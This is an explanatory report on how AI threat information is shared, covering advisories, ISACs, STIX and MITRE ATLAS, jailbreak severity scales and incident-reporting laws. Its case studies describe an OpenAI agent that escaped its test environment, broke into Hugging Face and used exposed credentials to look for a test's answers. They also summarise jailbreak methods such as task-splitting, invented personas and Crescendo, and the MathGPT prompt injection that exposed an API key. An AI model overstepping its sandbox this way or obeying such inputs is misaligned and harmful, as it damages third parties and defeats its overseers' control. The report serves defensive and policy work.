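# How information about AI threats is shared: exchanges, urgent advisories and long-term reports

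## Who exchanges information about AI threats, and why

Companies that make AI models, organisations that depend on them, security specialists, governments and researchers share information about attacks, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities. The practice grew out of cybersecurity, where industries have run organised exchanges since the late 1990s. Information about AI threats includes material that those early exchanges never handled, such as inputs that defeat a model's safeguards or a model that breaks out of its test environment.

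*Threat information* is any fact that helps someone detect, prevent or prepare for an attack or misuse. Once analysts have worked on it, practitioners call it *threat intelligence*. It reaches readers in two main forms. A *short-term advisory* is a brief warning to named recipients about a current danger that they should act on within hours, days or weeks. A *long-term threat report* analyses cases or trends over months or years, and readers use it to plan, improve safeguards and make policy.

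### What each party can see

Developers make AI models. Operators, such as hospitals, banks and websites that host datasets, run AI or other critical systems. Defenders are the people and teams who protect these systems. Governments and academic researchers also take part. The roles overlap. Microsoft, for example, develops models, runs one of the largest clouds and employs many defenders. But no party can see everything, which is the basic reason to share information.

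The victim of an attack may know in detail what happened but not which AI model was used, as a break-in in July 2026 shows. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use, found that an autonomous AI agent had entered its production systems through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved between internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how staff used a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline and work out which credentials the agent had touched. But the company did not know which model had powered the agent when it reported the break-in to law enforcement. In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Fatimah (2026) quotes Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue, who said afterwards that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because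 the agent was so sophisticated.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) confirmed the suspicion, announcing that the agent ran on its own models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and they had escaped the test environment and entered Hugging Face's database to look for the test's answers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the first disclosure "the victim's view", which the second one completed. OpenAI's later review found that the models had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. In two of them the models had only read data, which an account's owner can easily overlook until the developer gets in touch.

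Developers can see what a user asks a model to do, but often not why. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to analyze the attack logs, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, because a defender's question about an attack can look just like an attacker's. The staff finished the work with an open-weight model on their own machines.

Sometimes two companies see different parts of the same attacker's activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, labelled GTG-20006 and linked by the company to Russian state espionage, that ran much of its work through Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic could therefore see the group's planning, including more than 20 target organisations, many of them Ukrainian, and the automated workflows behind the phishing and malware. The group had also tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to send guests' traffic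 to its own servers. Microsoft (2026) had been tracking that part from the network side since early May under the name CaptiveCrunch, and attributed it to a group it calls Storm-2945. The security firm ReliaQuest had already published details of some of the activity, involving look-alike web domains, on 23 July. Part of the work of sharing information is establishing that different names refer to the same group.

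Governments have classified knowledge of who the attackers are and what they want, which private parties mostly have to infer. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, runs a Super Intelligence Security Center that is meant to bring such intelligence into joint work with industry and academia. Agencies also need the companies. Government Executive (2026) reported that a US memo of June 2026 told the FBI and other bodies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, chiefly so that national security staff could get the newest models sooner. The memo also directed senior officials to protect American models from foreign adversaries.

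Academic researchers usually lack access to developers' account records, victims' logs and state secrets. But they can test models from outside, compare several companies' products using the same method, and publish results without vendor approval. To investigate further, they need an invitation. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved, and agreed that the two organisations would publish their findings and the terms of the engagement.

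### Four kinds of danger

The phrase "AI threat" covers at least four kinds of danger, and who learns of a danger first depends on its kind.

Attacks *on* AI systems resemble attacks on any other software. For example, attackers have exploited a weakness in LiteLLM, a program for running and serving AI models, that let them take over the host machine and steal credentials. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts tracked 2,076 weaknesses in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, but confirmed attacks using only a handful of them.

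Attacks that *use* AI may have ordinary targets. The Russian campaign targeted mailboxes, phones and hotel networks, and the attackers used AI only as labour.

Software flaws found by AI may involve no attacker. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Anthropic's Mythos Preview and another Claude model to search old code, and fixed 271 bugs for a single release. The danger is that someone else with a similar model finds the same bugs before users install the fix.

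The fourth kind is harm that comes from a model's *own actions* when nobody asked for it. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a test score.

That incident also shows how the classification of a threat can change. On 16 July it looked like a criminal using AI. Five days later it turned out to be a developer's failure to contain its own models, so the remedy changed from hunting an intruder to repairing a test environment. During the incident, the models also found previously unknown flaws in software, whose makers had to be told separately.

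### The working vocabulary

A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use. An AI research agent named Hacktron found one in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let an outsider run commands on the system without logging in. Public vulnerabilities usually have a *CVE number*, which identifies them in a shared catalogue so that everyone knows which weakness is meant. This one is CVE-2026-1731. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and an *exploit* is the working method or code that takes advantage of it. According to Help Net Security, one group of attackers was exploiting the BeyondTrust vulnerability within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within seven.

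Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* defines a *zero-day* as a flaw that an attacker can exploit without the software's owner knowing about it. Once the flaw is public, specialists call it an *n-day*. N-days stay dangerous because many operators are slow to install patches and attackers can study a patch to work out what it fixed.

Defenders recognise attacks by their indicators and techniques. An *indicator* is a concrete trace, such as an internet address, a file fingerprint or an account pattern. A *technique* is a way of attacking that defenders can recognise even when the indicators change. The difference matters more now than it used to. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until they didn't. Once the malware is rebuilt, a shared fingerprint of the old file no longer helps, but defenders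 can still watch for the habit of luring victims through hotel Wi-Fi.

Defenders commonly name techniques by their entries in ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over the previous year. It counts 482 distinct techniques. The owners of about 65% of the accounts, for example, had used AI to disguise files or code. The sample leans towards well-documented cases because it includes only accounts with enough detail to map. The paper also reports that ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack by itself, which was what set the most dangerous attacker apart.

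A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In a September 2025 espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, the operators split the attack into small, separate tasks and gave the model invented personas. MITRE ATT&CK attributes the campaign to an actor with a likely link to China. *FMF Information Sharing*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists jailbreaks among a model's exploitable flaws. However, jailbreaks fit poorly into older systems for handling software vulnerabilities, because a jailbreak usually gets no CVE number and one patch seldom fixes it permanently.

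### From sector exchanges to AI

Organised sharing began with a US presidential directive, PDD-63, signed on 22 May 1998. The federal government then asked each critical infrastructure sector to set up an *information sharing and analysis center* (ISAC), through which its companies could tell one another about threats and vulnerabilities. The financial sector's center, FS-ISAC, opened on 1 October 1999. FS-ISAC says that its mission and those of the other ISACs expanded after the attacks of September 2001 to include physical threats.

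An ISAC collects reports from its members, analyses them and sends back warnings that members can act on. Most ISACs can issue warnings and receive incident reports around the clock. The National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs* says many have passed on relevant information faster than their government partners, though this is the ISACs' own assessment. Congress later gave companies legal protection for such exchanges in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act).

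The first steps specific to AI came in 2025. In March, the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, meaning abilities of advanced models that could cause large-scale harm. In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI.

In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's existing centre, argued against a separate ISAC for AI. It said that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has founded an ISAC for phishing. It added that its members already had forums on AI, and that nothing prevented the government from sending intelligence through them. IT-ISAC had an interest in protecting its own role, but its argument is a good one for attacks that use AI, since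 a bank's defenders handle an AI-written phishing email like any other phishing email. The argument is less persuasive for jailbreaks and for harm from a model's own actions, because the first people to know about these will often work for one of a few developers.

### Tactical, operational and strategic intelligence

Practitioners usually divide threat intelligence into three levels, according to the decision that the reader has to make.

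| Level | The reader's question | Typical content | Main readers | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | What do we block, patch or search for now? | Indicators, CVE numbers, immediate fixes | Defenders on duty, automated filters | Short-term advisory |
| Operational | Who is behind this campaign, and how do they work? | Targets, tools, techniques, sequence of events | Incident responders, security planners | Fuller advisories; case studies in long-term reports |
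| Strategic | What is changing, and where should effort go? | Trends over months or years | Executives, developers' safety teams, policymakers | Long-term threat report |

The boundaries between the levels are loose, and some practitioners place techniques at the tactical level. ISACs have worked mostly in the upper two rows. NDISAC, the defence industry's ISAC, quotes the 2006 US national infrastructure plan, which described ISACs as the "tactical and operational arms" of their sectors' information sharing.

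Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study year to 56% in the second, which is a good example of information at the strategic level. Defenders cannot use these figures to block anything, and better detection may explain part of the rise. But a developer can use them to decide where to put effort, and Anthropic says it expanded its detection of the behaviour associated with high scores.

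Long-term reports often include all three levels of information. Anthropic's September 2026 report opens its cyber section with trends, followed by case studies and indicators, for activity that the company had stopped as far back as December 2025. An internet address can become outdated much sooner, so indicators are most useful if partners receive them before the report is published. Anthropic says that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry "where appropriate".

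### Why 2026 raised the stakes

During 2026, models that find vulnerabilities at scale increased the amount of information that all these parties have to handle. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The number of newly published CVEs rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. In June, FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, expected about 66,000 for the whole year. At August's rate, the total would have passed that by about the end of September.

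Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, up from 309 a year earlier, and one update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433, up from 11, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Google's staff and tools had found 401 of the 433. Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in one month of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected companies early access to the model, according to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*. AI does not account for the whole increase in recorded vulnerabilities, since cataloguers have also been filling in old records and there is more software every year.

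Attackers use very few of these vulnerabilities. Google's analysts saw exploitation of 0.23% of those published in 2026. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, which is about two-thirds more per month. The US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities had shown no rise in July, and some specialists took that as evidence against the alarm, but Google's count is later and draws on its own observations. Zero-days grew from 8 a month to 11, so most of the increase came from n-days. The analysts think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and public announcements into exploits more quickly. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future put the average time from vulnerability to exploit at 24 hours in 2026, down from 72 the year before.

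Defenders receive a growing number of reports and have less time to find the small fraction that are dangerous. People limit how quickly they can respond, because someone still has to verify each finding, coordinate the fix and write the detection rules. Some AI companies have delayed the wide release of their strongest models so that key partners could patch first, Gold reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, is a US government attempt to check and rank the findings centrally. Much of the world's software relies on open-source code maintained by volunteers, who often lack the money or time to secure it, so even a prompt and correct warning can go unused.

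## What counts as AI threat information

Two companies that agree to share "threat information" may mean different things by it. One may expect a list of internet addresses to block, and the other early notice of what an unreleased model can do. *Thoughts*, Lucas's commentary on an AI exercise held by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argues that "information sharing" is too broad to tackle as a single problem because it covers many types of information and many pairings of giver and receiver. Knowing the type of information makes it much easier to decide who needs it and how soon.

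### Five types of information

Indicators are the easiest type to use. A defender's software checks the addresses in a log against a list and flags any matches. A match is weak evidence by itself, since attackers often rent servers that later pass to innocent customers. Only developers can check some of the indicators that matter for AI, such as a cluster of accounts that share payment details and send nearly identical requests.

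Techniques outlast indicators, but software cannot spot a technique by checking a list, so defenders need a detection rule or a trained analyst to identify it.

A vulnerability is a weakness in the target that exists even if no one has attacked it. A jailbreak is strictly closer to an exploit, though people often call it a vulnerability. The weakness lies in the model's training or in the filters around it, and the jailbreak is the input that takes advantage of that weakness. The input may be a whole conversation. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes Crescendo, a method documented by Microsoft in which a series of harmless-looking questions leads a model to restricted content, sometimes in fewer than ten exchanges.

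Jailbreaks are also less predictable than most exploits. A prompt that fails once may work when repeated or reworded, so a good report gives the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. A jailbreak may not lead to a breach, and Kumari relays Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone.

A capability of concern need not involve a flaw. A model that can find unknown vulnerabilities may be working exactly as its developer intended, so the developer has nothing to patch and can only restrict access or add safeguards. Developers try to decide in advance when to do so. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), each member company has published a framework for managing severe risks that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk.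 The frameworks set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one gets extra scrutiny, extra safeguards or both. The Forum concedes that these thresholds are hard to set and test for cyber risks.

The five types lose their value at very different speeds. The times below are rough.

| Type | How long it stays useful | Who can act on it | Harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Hours to months, until the attacker changes it | Defenders and their filters; developers, for account patterns | The attacker learns what defenders have noticed; an innocent account holder may come under suspicion |
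| Technique | Often years | Defenders and developers who write detection rules | Usually small, but other attackers may copy a new technique |
| Vulnerability | Until the last operator installs the patch | The software's maker, then operators | Severe before a patch exists, and still serious while operators are installing it |
| Jailbreak | Days to months, though variants may survive | The model's developer, and others whose models have the same weakness | Anyone with access to the model can try it at once |
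| Capability of concern | Months, until other models catch up | Developers, governments, and defenders who need time to prepare | Attackers learn which model to seek or steal; rivals learn commercial secrets |

The lifespan of jailbreaks is the least settled entry. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier by the end of the month. The classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies, blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also wrongly flagged more harmless coding requests.

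The components of jailbreaks stay useful longer than any single jailbreak. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much it cost to break four leading models. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that some successful jailbreaks were built from parts that anyone could find on public forums and code repositories in about 15 minutes. For the weakest model, Grok 4.5, the testers spent $58 on an attack that drew out harmful information in every field they tried. For the two strongest models, they found no *universal* jailbreak, which is one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

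One jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so when one developer receives a report of it, others may need that report too. Yet most developers exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which outsiders report flaws, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three categories

The Forum's members sort the same material into fewer boxes. Their 2025 agreement covers three categories, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines:

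- *Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws* may compromise the safety, security or intended working of frontier models. The examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material that a model learns from.
- *Threats* are directed at unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them. This category takes in the attackers themselves, their routes of attack and their indicators.
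- *Capabilities of concern* could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum's examples relate to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that act autonomously.

The information must also concern matters "unique to frontier AI", in the words of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum chose this narrow scope to bring together the teams that build the technical fixes. It also argues that under a vague mandate, participants receive too many reports that have no context or priority, and the people who most need a particular warning may never get it because nobody has named them as recipients.

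The argument is sensible, but the definitions leave out a good deal, most clearly attacks that use a model against somebody else. On a strict reading, the espionage that GTG-20006 ran through Claude is not a "threat", because the group was not trying to break into or manipulate a frontier model. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could share any jailbreak the group used, or the capability it relied on, but the definitions don't clearly cover its servers or its list of victims. In practice, members may share more than the definitions cover, since the Forum lets them use what they receive to profile attackers and detect misuse.

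The categories also exclude ordinary software flaws found by AI and everyday AI fraud, which rarely reaches the scale the Forum has in mind.

Some events have no attacker. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, in the Hugging Face break-in, the models under test also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The third category covers the *ability* to do this, under autonomy, but fits the event itself poorly. Other developers would want to know which containment measure failed, and that weakness was in the test environment, not the model.

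Near-misses, such as a model's failed attempt to leave its test environment, are in a similar position. The Frontier Model Forum says voluntary sharing generally suits such precursor events better than formal incident reports do, because they may matter for safety without being serious enough to report to an authority. But it doesn't mention them in any of its three categories.

### One incident on a checklist: MathGPT

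Recipients can tell roughly what a report contains from its category, but they need details to act on it. CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, has a checklist of these details for companies that volunteer information.

MathGPT was a public web application that answered maths questions. Language models of the time were bad at exact arithmetic, so the application had OpenAI's GPT-3 turn each question into computer code, then ran the code and displayed the result. In January 2023 a user entered instructions instead of a question, and the application ran the code that GPT-3 returned. Specialists call this *prompt injection*, in which someone puts instructions into the material a model processes and the model follows them against the developer's wishes. MITRE keeps a public record of the case, and the facts fit under the checklist's headings as follows.

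| Field | The MathGPT case | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Prompt injection exposed the application's secret key for GPT-3 and allowed the user to crash the application | Yes: the input and the code that the model wrote are both evidence |
| How detected | The user who carried out the attack told the teams behind MathGPT and Streamlit, the platform that hosted it | No |
| Affected model | GPT-3, which the application reached through OpenAI's paid interface | Yes |
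| Users | People who relied on the application could have lost access; its owner could have lost the budget for GPT-3 queries | No |
| Mitigations | The teams filtered certain prompts and replaced the key | Partly: filtering prompts is, replacing a key is not |
| Attribution | A known individual who disclosed the findings | No |
| Confidence | The facts justify high confidence, since the attacker described the method and the teams acted on it | No |

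Most of the form would work for reporting any computer break-in. The most important addition is the field for the affected model, because the same application may be safe with one model and unsafe with another, and a developer may change a model without changing its name. A useful entry therefore gives the model's version, the date and how the application accessed the model.

Replacing the stolen key is a stronger mitigation than filtering prompts, because it makes the old key useless, while a filter only stops the wordings its author thought of. Running model-written code in a sealed environment with no secrets in it is more reliable than a filter.

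The case also shows how one incident can yield several types of information with different lifespans. The stolen key stopped mattering when the teams replaced it. There was no hostile group to track, so nobody needed indicators. GPT-3 had shown no dangerous ability because it had only followed instructions. The vulnerability was in the application, which ran whatever code the model produced without checking it. The technique remains relevant because any product that runs model-written code unguarded has the same weakness, and many more products run such code in 2026 than in 2023.

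### STIX and MITRE ATLAS

Defenders who receive thousands of indicators a day need them in a form that software can process. The usual format is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard from the industry body OASIS. Version 2.1, which OASIS approved in 2021, breaks a report into typed objects, such as an indicator, a vulnerability, an attacker or a piece of malware, and records how they relate. An indicator object contains a pattern for software to match and the date from which it is valid. The sender can add a confidence score from 0 to 100, a label that restricts further sharing and an expiry date. The expiry date is useful because indicators go out of date quickly, but senders don't always include it.

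STIX suits attacks that merely use AI, since their phishing sites and malware look like any others. It suits jailbreaks much less well because version 2.1 has no built-in object for a model, a prompt or a success rate. Anyone can define an extension with extra fields, but the recipient's software can't do much with them unless it supports the same extension. Without a shared extension, the important parts of a jailbreak report are sent as free text, which someone has to read.

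MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, as ATT&CK does for conventional systems. It lists attackers' goals, techniques, possible mitigations and documented cases, including MathGPT. Prompt injection and jailbreaking have separate numbered entries, so companies can refer to the same technique by number. MITRE also publishes the catalogue in STIX, a format that security tools can load directly. In October 2025, MITRE added entries, developed with the security company Zenity, on techniques for attacking AI agents.

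ATLAS covers attacks on AI models and ATT&CK covers attacks that use them, although Guru and colleagues noted that an entry for self-directed agents is missing. Both catalogues describe the behaviour of adversaries, so neither clearly covers a model that breaks into another company's systems during a test. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still described the classification of frontier AI risks as emerging and evolving.

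MITRE also collects reports of individual attacks on AI systems through its AI Incident Sharing initiative, which it launched in October 2024 with more than a dozen companies. The initiative accepts reports from anyone, removes identifying details and shares the results with trusted members. This partly solves a problem with public catalogues, which depend on victims or researchers who are willing to be named.

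### How serious is a jailbreak?

People can share a name for a technique without knowing how worried to be about it. That uncertainty led to the suspension of a leading model, Anthropic's Fable 5, soon after its release on 9 June 2026. The Amazon researchers had got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and put export controls on Fable 5 and a sister model on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

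Meanwhile, Anthropic had tested older and weaker models, its own and other companies', and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all those it tried could produce the same demonstration. Developers and officials had no agreed way to express that difference, so Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published an early version in July. The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November, and it is open for comment until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that the two are strikingly similar, and that the Forum advises against relying on its version yet.

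Both versions have four axes. *Capability gain* is how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. *Breadth*, which the Forum calls capability scope, is the range of tasks it works on. *Ease of weaponisation*, or deployment, is how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into a running attack. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. The Forum scores each axis from 0 to 3.

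Two invented cases show how the scoring works. In the first, somebody posts a prompt on a public forum that makes a coding model scan a website for one old, well-documented flaw. A beginner can paste it in and let the model do the rest, but any free scanner finds the same flaw. In the second, a specialist spends weeks and a large computing budget on a "master key" that makes a model find unknown vulnerabilities and write malware as if it had no safeguards. The specialist reports the key privately to the model's developer. Anyone who has the key can use it without skill.

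| Axis | A score of 0 | A score of 3 | Old-flaw prompt | Master key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Similar to the model without safeguards | 0 | 3 |
| Breadth | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can run it with little effort | 3 | 3 |
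| Discoverability | Needs great expense, special access or infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 6 | 9 |

The total scores differ less than the dangers do, which is why capability gain has a special role. In the Forum's framework, it limits how far the other scores can move the final rating. In Anthropic's draft, an assessor who scores capability gain at zero stops there and files the jailbreak as informational, the lowest of five levels. The old-flaw prompt therefore gets the lowest rating, however many people have seen it. Sharing information carelessly can also make a jailbreak more severe. If the report on the master key leaked, its discoverability score would rise from 0 to 3 and its total would reach the maximum of 12.

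Assessors can easily confuse capability gain, which concerns skill at hacking, with ease of weaponisation, which concerns skill at handling language models. Anthropic also lowers the capability gain if the model produces many wrong answers among the right ones, because the attacker then needs the expertise to tell them apart. Its draft allows assessors to raise the final level but never to lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer did not expect to have a fix soon.

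Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the design to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software vulnerabilities. Unlike a vulnerability's basic CVSS score, which normally stays the same, a jailbreak's score falls as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in very common software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have rated as severe, but the same jailbreak rates zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

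The moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it gives a jailbreak of a well-guarded model a low score if a rival's badly guarded model will do the same task, even though the harm to a victim is the same. The worst-guarded model on the market could therefore lower everyone's scores. Anthropic also had an interest in such a scale, since on its own evidence the Amazon technique would have scored close to zero. Amazon helped draft it, which is some reassurance. Both versions cover only hacking, so they can't be used to score a jailbreak that draws out advice on biological weapons.

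### A worrying test score and a possible student

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and the model breaks into a simulated company network without help. The result is threat information because it helps others prepare, even though there is no attacker, victim, flaw or harmful event, and there are no indicators to block. The model's ability is also a capability of concern if the result crosses the developer's threshold.

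The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) points out that evaluations vary a great deal in the strength of the evidence they provide. Anyone who receives a result needs to know how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use and whether anybody was defending the network. Even a sound score measures only ability. Risk also depends on who can get access to the model and what attackers can already do without it. If the model leaves the test environment, as OpenAI's did, the developer also has an intrusion, stolen credentials and affected companies to report.

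The suspicious account is harder to classify. Its user asks a model to explain how a piece of malware works, then to write an exploit for a practice machine, then how to move from one machine to the next. The user could be an intruder rehearsing or a student doing coursework. Anthropic lists malware analysis and education among benign uses of Fable 5, but classes exploit development and movement between machines as high-risk because attackers and professional testers do the same things. They differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission, and a developer often cannot see either.

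The account is not yet an indicator, since nobody has shown that there was an attack. STIX likewise has separate objects for "observed data" and indicators. The developer can block the risky requests, keep watching, and describe the sequence of requests to other developers as a possible technique, marked as low confidence and without the user's details. If another company then connects the sequence to a real intrusion, the account details become an indicator worth sharing. If the developer circulates the name before then, a student may lose accounts at several companies because of a guess.

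## Voluntary sharing, mandatory incident reports and incident response

A developer with only a weak suspicion about an account is free to decide whom to tell. After more serious events, the law may require the company to notify an authority by a deadline. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this duty from two activities that people often confuse with it.

*Information sharing* is an ongoing, mutual exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to learn about dangers before they cause harm. *Incident reporting* is formally notifying an authority, within a set time after a defined event, that the event has happened. The information usually goes one way, from a company to a regulator. *Incident response* is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it. The affected company's staff lead this work in real time and may bring in lawyers,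 forensic specialists or government agencies.

The Forum insists on the difference for practical reasons. Companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report, and an authority that receives reports may not have the staff to act on them. The first problem could arise under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Act's reporting deadline runs from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred with one of its models. The reporting section makes no exception for facts learned through an exchange, so a tip from a competitor could trigger the deadline.

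In practice the activities overlap. A company that has 24 hours to notify an authority is still fighting the intrusion when it writes the notice. Under NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important services, authorities must respond to an early warning, within 24 hours where possible, and give advice if the company asks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, invites reports from companies that have no duty to send them. It uses these reports to identify campaigns and warn potential targets, according to Chris Butera, a senior CISA official quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

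One duty in the new state laws fits none of the Forum's categories. New York will require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. California already requires similar summaries, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are compulsory, like incident reports, but developers must send them whether or not anything has gone wrong.

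### Who must report, and by when

The main reporting laws require reports from different parties. NIS2 and the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) require them from the victim of an attack, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act from the maker of a vulnerable product, and the EU AI Act, the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 from the company that built the AI. Several companies may therefore have to report a single event, each to a different authority.

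| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system causes death, other serious harm, major disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after the provider learns of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | Original date August 2026, but the "Digital Omnibus" amendments move the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later |
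| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | First report within 2 days (critical infrastructure), 5 (serious cybersecurity breach), 10 (death) or 15 (other serious harm) | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, for companies that signed it |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An attacker exploits a vulnerability in a digital product, or a severe incident affects the product's security | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
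| NIS2 | A significant incident at an operator in a listed sector | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | National response team or authority | Yes, through national laws |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, an appropriate authority | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
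| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in the urgent case, an appropriate authority | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| US CIRCIA rule | A substantial cyber incident at a covered company, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes the incident occurred; 24 hours after the payment | CISA | No |

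The code of practice is voluntary, but since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines in days for these reports.

CIRCIA dates from 2022 but still has no final rule. CISA sent the rule's text to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still open on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. The rule would apply to most companies above small-business size in 16 critical sectors.

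In both state laws, a "critical safety incident" has to meet one of four descriptions, which Mayer Brown (2025) sets out for California:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

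A *catastrophic risk* is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York amended its act to align it with California's but kept a much shorter reporting deadline. Large developers that fail to report in New York will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

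### A fast document and a slow one

NIS2 is the clearest example of staged reporting. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, the operator sends an *early warning*, which needs to indicate only whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and any indicators of compromise it has. A final report is due within a month of that notification and covers the likely root cause, the measures taken and any effects in other countries. If the incident is still going on then, the operator sends a progress report instead, and sends the final report after it has dealt with the incident.

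The early warning works like a short-term advisory, since it lets the authority alert other operators while the danger is current. The final report is closer to a case study in a long-term threat report. Because the same duty covers both, the company can report quickly at first and thoroughly later, and the authority can demand the final report if the company loses interest after sending the warning.

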